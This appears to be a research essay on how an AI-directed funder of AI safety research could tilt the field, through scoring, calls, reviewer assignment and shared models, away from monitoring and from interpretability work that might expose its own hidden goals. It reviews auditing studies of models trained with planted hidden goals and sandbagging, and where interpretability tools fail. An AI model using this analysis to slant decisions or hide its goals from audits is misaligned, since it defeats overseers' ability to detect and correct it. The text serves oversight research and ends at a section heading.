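Bowkis and colleagues focus their argument on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An AI trained on human approval of such work learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that people tend to miss. The paper mostly discusses research findings and overall judgments of a model's safety, but it also names steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions as an important task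 of this type.

An AI that selects grants learns what reviewers find convincing if it is trained on past winning proposals, as La Caixa's was, or adjusted until the staff are satisfied. A proposal to improve a score on a standard test is easy to defend, whereas a proposal to study whether the test measures anything important may look vague. The programme could drift towards the first kind without serving anyone's hidden goal, and reviewers with the same preference would see nothing wrong.

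The AI could also have preferences that no reviewer shares. Bowkis and colleagues warn of "alien mistakes", errors so unlike human ones that reviewers may not think to look for them. They also note that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model that scores proposals might respond to signs that a similar model drafted them, even if nobody intended it to.

Another danger is that many projects could make the same error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper would wrongly clear an unsafe model 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong together about six times in a million. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 10%. A funder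 that judges proposals one at a time can easily pay for ten such projects, since each is reasonable on its own.

Most sciences eventually correct errors like these through further work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because people may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. In grant-making, mistakes are also hard to find because a rejected project produces no results to show that the rejection was wrong.

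They also describe a later stage of automation in which AIs do most of the research, while people set the broad direction, allocate resources and judge the results, much as a funding body does. An AI-directed funder would take over part of the work still left to people.

An unintended tilt requires only one of the five premises behind the motive for a deliberate one, that funding choices change what researchers do, so it is the more likely explanation for any tilt that people find. The two should look somewhat different, because an unintended tilt would favor work that reviewers find easy to approve, while a deliberate one would steer money away from work that endangers the AI. They would be hardest to tell apart in work such as reading a model's goals from its internals, which could threaten a misaligned AI and is also difficult for reviewers to judge.

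## How can a funder bend a field when every grant is defensible?

A funder can change what a field concludes without pressuring any researcher or interfering with anyone's results. Researchers usually disagree about what to study and how to study it, so the funder only needs to keep funding those whose approach suits it. Changing a field's findings through the choice of whom to fund is called a selection effect. Medicine offers the clearest example, because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products.

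### Heart drugs and the wrong measure

In the late 1970s, some cardiologists hoped to prevent heart attacks with drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. The idea was plausible because arrhythmias set off most heart attacks. Researchers could test it by counting deaths, which was expensive and took years, or by counting irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Irregular beats were a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about.

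*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how the drug companies then chose which researchers to fund. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed the idea, had warned that the drugs might themselves endanger patients, and the researchers around him used deaths as their main measure. Joel Morganroth was more enthusiastic about the drugs and counted irregular heartbeats instead. The companies funded Morganroth and others who took his approach, and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should judge such drugs. They gave the sceptics no funding but didn't attack them. When Winkle, another early enthusiast, noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

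Morganroth was honest, and he held the same views before and after the companies backed him. But the companies' money let researchers like him publish many papers, and those researchers went on to write textbooks and advise the FDA. Counting beats became the default, even among researchers with no company funding.

Eventually a large trial counted deaths. After ten months, 7.7% of patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 3% of those on a placebo, according to the summary *Cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*. By then doctors were prescribing these drugs widely. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

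### A simulation with incorruptible researchers

The money might have influenced the researchers, perhaps unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it couldn't. Twenty simulated researchers compare two treatments, A and B. A works 50% of the time and B 45%, but the researchers don't know this at the start. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they think is better. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

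The researchers' methods differ, so some of their tests make B look better than it is and others make it look worse. A company that sells B funds anyone whose method makes B look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money only pays for extra trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the methods of someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs a lot of trials.

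The company's funding therefore exposes everyone to more results that favour B and gives the researchers who produce them more successors. Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on A, and larger sums made it less likely still. When every researcher used an equally accurate method, the company had no differences in accuracy to select on, and the effect disappeared.

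The simulation can't show how strong the effect is in a real field, because the researchers chose its numbers for illustration. Even with no company involved, communities with more varied methods were more likely to settle on the worse treatment. But the simulation does show that a field can become biased without any biased researchers when methods vary, the system rewards productivity, and a funder chooses selectively.

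AI safety research already uses varied methods and, much like other sciences, rewards productivity. In the heart-drug case, though, the cardiologists were all trying to answer the same question, and the funding led them to the wrong answer. A tilted safety funder could also choose which questions to fund. A question that nobody has the money to study goes unanswered, which is harder to notice than a wrong answer.

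### The size of the effect in medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

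The reviewers looked for flaws that might explain the difference, such as poor randomisation, and found the sponsored studies no worse than the others. Blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the real treatment, was better in the sponsored studies. Someone checking these studies one by one for the usual faults would have found little to object to.

Not all of that difference comes from choosing whom to fund. According to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of psychiatric drugs that differed only in their funding, and attributed most of the effect to publication bias, in which unfavourable results stay unpublished. So Cochrane's figures are better read as the combined effect of everything a sponsor can do.

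### One grant round, worked through

Suppose a grant programme receives 60 applications about monitoring AI systems and 60 about another safety subject. The two groups are equally good, and the programme can fund 40 of the 120 applications. Fair scoring would give each subject about 20 grants.

Now suppose that the AI doing the scoring subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation from every monitoring application and adds the same amount to every other one. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and a quarter of one is enough to lift an average proposal from the middle of the pile to about the 60th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff *c* has to satisfy

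½[1 − Φ(*c* − 0.25)] + ½[1 − Φ(*c* + 0.25)] = ⅓

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The solution is *c* ≈ 0.44. About 42% of the applications in the favoured subject then succeed, compared with 24% of those on monitoring, which makes 25 grants against 15. (If the programme kept its old cutoff and let its spending rise slightly, the rates would be 43% and 25%, or 26 grants against 15.) If the AI adds and subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation, the rates are 37% and 30%, or 22 grants against 18.

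The larger tilt moves only five of the 40 grants, all between proposals close to the cutoff. A monitoring proposal loses its grant to the tilt only if a fair score would have put it within about a quarter of a standard deviation above the cutoff. Given how weakly UKRI's reviewers agree, two of them scoring the same proposal would differ by about one standard deviation on average, four times as much as the AI's adjustment.

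Disagreement among reviewers hides the tilt in any single decision. Over 60 applications, those disagreements largely cancel out because they go in both directions, but the AI's adjustment doesn't, because it lowers every monitoring score by the same amount.

### When applicants follow the grants

The imbalance grows if researchers notice which subject gets the money. Suppose there are again 120 applications and 40 grants in each round, and the applications split between the two subjects in the same proportion as the previous round's grants.

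| Round | Grants with a tilt of a quarter of a standard deviation (favoured subject, monitoring) | Grants with a tilt of a tenth (favoured subject, monitoring) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 15 | 22, 18 |
| 2 | 30, 10 | 24, 16 |
| 3 | 34, 6 | 26, 14 |
| 4 | 36, 4 | 28, 12 |
| 5 | 38, 2 | 30, 10 |

With the larger tilt, an application in the favoured subject is about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as one on monitoring, so the ratio between the subjects grows about 1.7-fold each round. At a constant rate, it would reach about 15 to 1 after five rounds. The table shows 19 to 1 because the favoured subject makes up a growing share of applications and raises the cutoff, which hurts the marked-down proposals most. With the smaller tilt, the ratio reaches 3 to 1. In both cases, the slant in the AI's scoring stays the same from the first round to the fifth. By then, the programme can truthfully say that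 it receives hardly any applications about monitoring.

These figures are an upper bound, because real researchers can't change subject so easily. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH offers of funding for particular topics and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move scientists even to a marginally different topic. In an earlier draft, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a small change took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. In the example above, the larger tilt makes an application in the favoured subject worth only 1.7 times as much as one on monitoring. If the draft's estimate held for AI safety, few established researchers would switch for that.

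Even if only a fifth of applicants choose their subject afresh each round and the rest keep theirs, the larger tilt still produces a split of 29 grants to 11 by the fifth round.

AI safety researchers may also be easier to redirect than biomedical ones, since many of them are new. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its spending on technical AI safety, security and field-building was $351 million in 2025 and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Roughly two-thirds of the 2026 spending would therefore be new, and some of it will fund people who don't have to give up an earlier specialty. They resemble the newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation, who learn their methods from whoever is most productive when they arrive.

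*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through a comparable upheaval, the rise of deep learning. Earlier studies had often found that changing direction harms a scientist's career, but during this shift the effect depended on the circumstances. Successful scientists and large, long-established teams adapted more slowly. A tilt would probably have the least effect on researchers like these and the most on students deciding what to work on.

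### Decisions before and after the score

An AI-directed funder could also tilt a field without adjusting any scores, through the wording of its calls for proposals. Scientists in Myers's data were far more likely to apply when a topic resembled their previous work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the closest 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, while the size of the budget mattered much less. This reluctance to change subject, which also slows the drift in the table, means that a call written around one group's methods will bring in that group and few others.

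A slanted call for proposals can even look like a success. Myers found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, perhaps productive enough to justify the extra cost of attracting them. The programme's staff would then see strong proposals and good results, and have no reason to wonder who hadn't applied.

Access to models can steer research too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. The company lists research directions it finds promising, several of which involve adapting a model and seeing what changes, and says the list is deliberately incomplete. The offer is aboveboard, but credits for a tool are worth most to projects that need it. Likewise, a funder that provides computing time or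 access to a model's internals makes some projects possible and delays others, even if it gives every project the same cash.

Even if people still score the proposals, an AI that assigns the reviewers can influence the outcome by sending proposals on one subject to stricter reviewers. It could justify every assignment by the reviewer's expertise. Its influence can also grow over time, because researchers who win grants become the field's recognised experts and review later proposals. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 34% of the academic editors who handled such papers had ties to one of four large technology companies, compared with 21% of the papers' authors. Papers on how the platforms work had relatively few industry ties. The study can't show that company money caused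 that pattern, but the pattern is consistent with a selection effect.

Milestones can push a project towards a proxy, because quick, countable results are easier to write into a grant agreement than slow or uncertain ones. A cardiologist could promise to report on irregular heartbeats within a few weeks, but reporting on deaths would take years. An AI that set quick milestones would appear only to be insisting on accountability.

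Small differences in renewal rates compound. If a funder renews 80% of its grants in one subject and 70% in another each time, then after four renewals it is still supporting 41% of the original projects in the first subject and 24% in the second. Staged competitions have a similar effect, because later stages can only choose among the teams that survived the earlier ones. In *Oh Laude-y!* (2026), Bak-Coleman, a critic of technology-industry funding, describes a contest run by the Laude Institute, a nonprofit funder. A committee picks eight teams to receive $250,000 each, and six months later those teams compete for $10 million. By choosing the eight, the committee largely settles what kind of work can win the $10 million.

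These decisions add up. An AI that controlled several of them could bias each one so slightly that a check on any single stage would find almost nothing.

### One model advising many funders

The option of applying to another funder is worth much less if the funders all take advice from the same AI system.

The table shows the chance that a proposal wins at least one grant after applying to three hypothetical funders, each of which supports a third of the applications it receives. It uses the larger tilt from the worked example and treats the funders' judgments as independent, which is a mild simplification given how little reviewers agree.

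| How the three funders decide | Monitoring proposal | Proposal in the favoured subject |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own fair judgment | 70% | 70% |
| One is tilted and two are fair | 66% | 74% |
| All follow one fair model's scores | 33% | 33% |
| All follow one tilted model's scores | 24% | 42% |

When three funders share a model, applying to all three amounts to applying once. This causes most of the harm to individual applicants, even when the model is fair. Sharing a model also stops the other funders from compensating for a tilt. The two subjects end up eight percentage points apart when one of the three funders is tilted, and 18 points apart when all three use the same tilted model.

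Economists and computer scientists call this an algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the founding work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation separately but leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because the organisations all make the same mistakes. The paper also notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Funders could therefore use different models without necessarily losing accuracy, but the choice of model would still change who gets a grant.

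*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides large-scale evidence from hiring. It covers about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, in an older study of 108 large firms, the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

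AI safety research has fewer than 25 funders for a rejected applicant to try. On the other hand, in the simulation, every pymetrics applicant would have been recommended by at least one of the algorithms the company had built. Three funders using the same model with the same instructions would differ less from one another than those algorithms did.

Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company, and concluded that using several is "not a panacea".

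Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about monoculture. They doubt that it makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and think that concerns about people's agency count partly in its favour. Shared rejections are also harmless when they are correct, since a proposal with a fatal flaw ought to fail everywhere. And if several funders use one model, an auditor has only one model to examine, and a correction reaches every funder at once. These are good reasons not to object to shared models in general, but they are less reassuring about a hidden tilt, which also reaches every funder using the model until somebody finds it.

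The same model may also help write the applications. Researchers already ask AI systems which ideas are promising and what a funder is likely to support. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a *Nature* study in which James Evans and colleagues analysed 41 million research papers and found that AI tools favoured well-established fields over the exploration of new ideas. The study covered papers, not grant proposals, but an assistant with a similar tendency would narrow the range of proposals before any funder saw them.

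A slight nudge at this stage could matter as much as slanted scoring. If an assistant persuaded six of the 60 monitoring researchers in the worked example to apply in the other subject, that subject would have 66 applications and monitoring would have 54. A fair funder would then award 22 grants to the other subject and 18 to monitoring, the same split as the smaller tilt produces. Both subjects would have a success rate of one-third, so an auditor would also need to check how the mix of applications had changed and what advice the applicants had received.

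### How much of the field one funder can reach

The damage a tilted programme can do depends on its share of the field's funding, and the largest funder is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. (The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a slightly higher outside estimate of about $400 million for 2025.) In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

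Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to work on rigorous alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. By comparison, the UK's Alignment Project has £27 million in total for 60 grants, including its partners' contributions, according to UK AISI.

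If Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion this year, Resolution's grant accounts for 16% of it, so a funder could shift the balance of the field with one or two decisions. Such large decisions attract more attention than a few hundred small ones, but they leave an auditor with no series of similar choices to compare. Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approvals, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. If an AI system took over the investigation, that person would be the main safeguard.

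Other funders are the most obvious limit on a tilt. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised that money in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a round of 11 grants totalling more than $5 million. An organisation with several backers can survive losing one of them, although a few of these grants together are much smaller than Resolution's.

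Funders that look separate may also get their money from the same source. FAR.AI has its own grant programme for academics and independent researchers, and its *Grantmaking* page says a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, pays for it. Resolution's grant likewise includes a small budget for supporting researchers elsewhere. If a tilted funder chose which organisations could hand out its money, it could influence grants it never saw.

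Independent money can even make a tilt worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their simulation that supported the most productive researchers, whatever their views. The company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive, so they qualified for public money too, and the community became less likely to find the better treatment. When the public funder ignored company-funded trials, the community did significantly better. In AI safety, a second funder that judges applicants by their publications would partly reward the first funder's choices.

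AI companies' own research further limits a funder's influence, since no outside grant programme decides what their staff study. Resolution describes its grant as bringing rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the leading companies, which suggests that the companies have far more resources. If a grant programme neglected monitoring, these companies could keep working on it. But they would then be the main source of evidence about whether their own monitoring works, which outside funding is partly meant to prevent.

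Finally, researchers can resist a funder's influence. They argue with funders, work on unfashionable questions in their spare time and sometimes overturn the assumptions that earned them their grants. Several of the company-funded scientists helped lead the trial that exposed the harm done by the heart drugs. But its first results appeared in 1989, ten years after Lown's warning, and the trial required someone willing to pay for a study that counted deaths.

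## How could interpretability grants leave the funder's own workings unexamined?

Interpretability could reveal a hidden goal more directly than most oversight research because it examines the model's internals. An AI-directed funder could support the field generously by funding work on other models, and still remain unexamined. It would usually have a good reason to fund that work, because the methods are immature and researchers can test them most rigorously on models where they already know the answer.

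### What the main methods detect and miss

As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The main interpretability methods all use these activations, and each has some things it can't detect, even when researchers apply it well.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers label texts, for instance as harmful or harmless requests, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the model's activations on each text. The probe then scores new text for that one concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can only probe for concepts they have already thought of and defined well. A probe can also pick up a pattern that accompanies the concept but that the model doesn't use.

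A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and people or other models then label the entries by looking at the texts that trigger them. This could reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for, but the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

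In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a method in which they had invested heavily. Ordinary probes recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, including some disguised in ways that the training examples didn't cover, while probes built on sparse autoencoders did distinctly worse. The team cut back its basic research on the method and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they still found it useful for spotting flaws in datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods on probing tasks of that kind. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those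 features.

Circuit tracing aims to explain how a model arrives at an answer. For a given prompt or task, it produces a graph of the internal components that contributed and how they influenced one another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that these graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. The early graphs didn't explain how a model selects which earlier words to draw on, a gap that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to fill in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Sharkey and colleagues add that a circuit can describe a model's average behaviour on a task well but individual cases poorly. Researchers have also mostly chosen simple tasks, which makes the method look easier to apply than it is.

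The newest methods use a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle takes in activations and a question about them, and answers in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the paper also reports that its oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty, and that the test models had only narrow, planted changes. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), improved versions still hallucinate frequently.

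A natural language autoencoder works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

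Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, *h̄* is the average activation, and the double bars denote distance. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

That score doesn't require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the text's theme right but often invent details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript. More speculatively, the team worries that a model may hold some information in a form that it can't put into words.

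*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can pick out an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better. The paper also cites evidence that descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge instead of the target model's, and that some tests of describing models can be solved from the conversation alone.

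Karvonen and colleagues had tried to rule out that shortcut by teaching models facts about fictional people, then giving the oracle only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so it was extracting information that wasn't in the text, though not very reliably.

### Searching for a planted goal

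Blind auditing exercises test how much these methods help in practice. Researchers plant a goal or habit in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

For one such exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors had to find the single motive behind the model's odd behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

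Success in the early versions of this exercise depended heavily on access to the training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note. A real hidden goal might not come from any identifiable set of documents, so they had an AI agent audit the same model without that data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a big improvement, but even with the autoencoder the agent failed at least 85% of the time.

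Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader exercise, planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each behaviour in four ways to produce 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the target model's internals. The tool used a second model to write varied opening passages for the target to continue.

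Interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. The table shows the average change across five tools.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confessing it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Examples of the behaviour | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
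| Examples of the behaviour | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Part of the problem was that the agent didn't always use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

One of the planted behaviours was like that of a biased reviewer: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the interpretability tools helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

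Despite these results, auditors may still need interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Their own agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models, so a newer agent would probably find more. But a behaviour planted through narrow extra training may be easier to find than a goal that developed more diffusely.

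### What a model knows about its own blind spots

An AI-directed funder would need to know which interpretability methods fail to reveal its workings before it could favour them. It might learn this by observing its own internal states, and researchers have begun to test whether models can do that.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and correctly named the concept, such as text in capital letters. Some other models did so less often. Claude also called the injected thought "overly intense", though the paper warns that this detail may be an embellishment.

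Other studies disagree about the extent of this ability. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that under some prompts, models' answers and hidden states carry information about whether researchers had injected a concept, and which one. Part of the effect was less specific, because injections also shifted answers to confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the view in its title, which implies that a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it.

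*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It counts a report as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends causally on the internal state it describes, and doesn't rely on clues in the model's earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from translating the state directly into words. The study found that internal changes caused the reports and argues that its results support a functional kind of self-monitoring.

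Even on that reading, noticing a concept that someone has just inserted takes much less self-knowledge than knowing how one's goals are stored and whether a particular method would find them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to state the trigger for a behaviour researchers have implanted in it, even when the researchers can detect the trigger by other means. Models do seem to know something about their own behaviour. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to disclose their planted habits, many readily admitted them when asked. But a model can know what it does without knowing what a probe would detect in its activations.

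A simpler possibility is that the AI reads published research on where interpretability methods fail, such as the results on sparse autoencoders or the limits of activation oracles, as any programme officer could. It wouldn't learn from the papers whether its own goal fell into a gap, but it would learn which methods tend to fail and on what kinds of model. That would be enough for it to tilt funding, at least roughly, towards methods likely to miss its goal.

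A funder that only wanted to avoid being examined would just have to recognise proposals to study itself or closely related models, and applicants normally name the models they plan to study.

### Two sound proposals

Suppose two equally good teams each ask for $500,000 over two years, and the programme can fund only one of them.

The small-model team wants to make natural language autoencoders more accurate. It would work on Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and score its results against known facts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes this approach. One of its tests uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and checks whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal the writer's native language. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 phrasings, to see whether it can state the language itself.

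The frontier team wants to apply several methods to one of the most capable current models, in which nobody has planted anything. The developer has agreed to give the team access. The team would record what each method suggests about the model's goals, note where the results differ, and test the suggestions independently.

A reviewer could have good reasons to prefer the small-model proposal. Known answers expose failures that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as the 9% recovery rate for sparse autoencoders. Other researchers can download the model and repeat the work. The proposal also needs little compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in only 10 hours on a single AI chip. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took 576 chip-hours (a day and a half on 16 chips), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the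 method may require too much compute for frontier models.

The reviewer could add that the frontier team might find nothing, and that this would mean little. Let *p* be the initial probability that the model has a hidden goal, and *d* the probability that an audit finds such a goal if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden goal after an audit that finds nothing is

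*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If *d* is 15%, the best result in Anthropic's exercise, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 8.6%. If *d* is 58%, as with the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls to 4.5%. It is therefore reasonable to want better methods before spending money on frontier audits.

A reviewer who preferred the frontier proposal could use the same formula. Both values of *d* come from behaviours planted in older models, and nobody knows the right value for a goal that arose during a frontier model's ordinary training. Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on toy models could encourage methods that don't carry over to realistic settings where safety matters more.

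Researchers can also gather useful evidence when they have no known answers to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a scenario as a test, so they changed the scenarios in ways that should have made this more or less likely. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or equally often in all eleven evaluations. An early version of the model also sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages, and the descriptions helped the team trace the problem to faulty training data.

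### Ten choices in a row

Suppose the programme receives a similar pair of proposals ten rounds in a row and picks the small-model one every time. All ten projects could succeed. Auditors might go from finding 15% of planted goals in small models to finding 60%, and other researchers could confirm the result.

People still wouldn't know whether the 60% applied to larger models or to goals that nobody had planted. They also wouldn't know how often the methods contradict one another on a frontier model, or how often a suspicious reading has an innocent cause. Few outside researchers would have experience auditing such a model, and none of the programme's grantees would have looked inside the model that chose the grants.

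Progress on small models could even make people overconfident. A developer might assume that *d* was 60% for its own model and conclude that a clean audit had reduced a 10% risk to 4.3%. If *d* were really 5% for that model, the risk would still be about 9.5%. Success on small models would then be a misleading proxy, as irregular heartbeats were in the heart drug trials.

Developers, though, can examine their own models without a grant. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. If one of those models had run a grant programme, its funding decisions wouldn't have prevented the audits.

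But grants can still influence the methods available to developers. Two of the researchers who developed activation oracles had support from Coefficient Giving and worked on the project with Anthropic staff. A tilt in funding could slow work of this kind.

### Telling caution from a tilt

A cautious, honest funder might make the same ten choices, because always backing frontier work would mean paying people to use unproven methods where mistakes are hard to catch. If an honest funder preferred the small-model proposal in 80% of such pairs, it would pick that proposal ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the run alone is weak evidence of a tilt.

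Comparing an AI funder with human funders helps only a little, because honest funders can have different priorities. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund realistic applications of methods that use a model's internals, and less eager to fund toy models and interpretability benchmarks, though it offered money for those too. An AI could even defend cutting all interpretability funding by pointing out that the best tools in AuditBench didn't use the models' internals.

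The programme's rejections of proposals to study frontier models would be more informative. General caution about unproven methods applies to every developer's models, so it wouldn't explain the difference if the programme funded such work on other models but kept objecting to work on its own model or closely related ones. Lack of access might explain it, so a fair comparison would include only teams that already had the developer's permission.

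Another useful check is how the funder responds when a team addresses its objections. The frontier team could plant a known goal in a copy of the model and audit both the copy and the original. This would give an estimate of *d* for a frontier model, although a planted goal might be easier to find than a natural one. A funder that had sincerely objected to the lack of known answers should rate the new version higher. A cautious funder should also be able to say in advance what success rate on small models would persuade it to support frontier work. If researchers reached that rate and the funder raised a new objection, its caution would be harder to believe.

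The funder's choices in other subjects can also indicate whether the tilt is intended. If it readily supports theoretical work with no clear measure of success, it can't consistently reject frontier interpretability for lacking one. If it avoids hard-to-measure work in every subject, the tilt is more likely unintended. The funder's own model would still go unexamined, but rewriting the selection criteria might be enough to correct that.

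## How could evaluation grants favour tests that the funder can pass?

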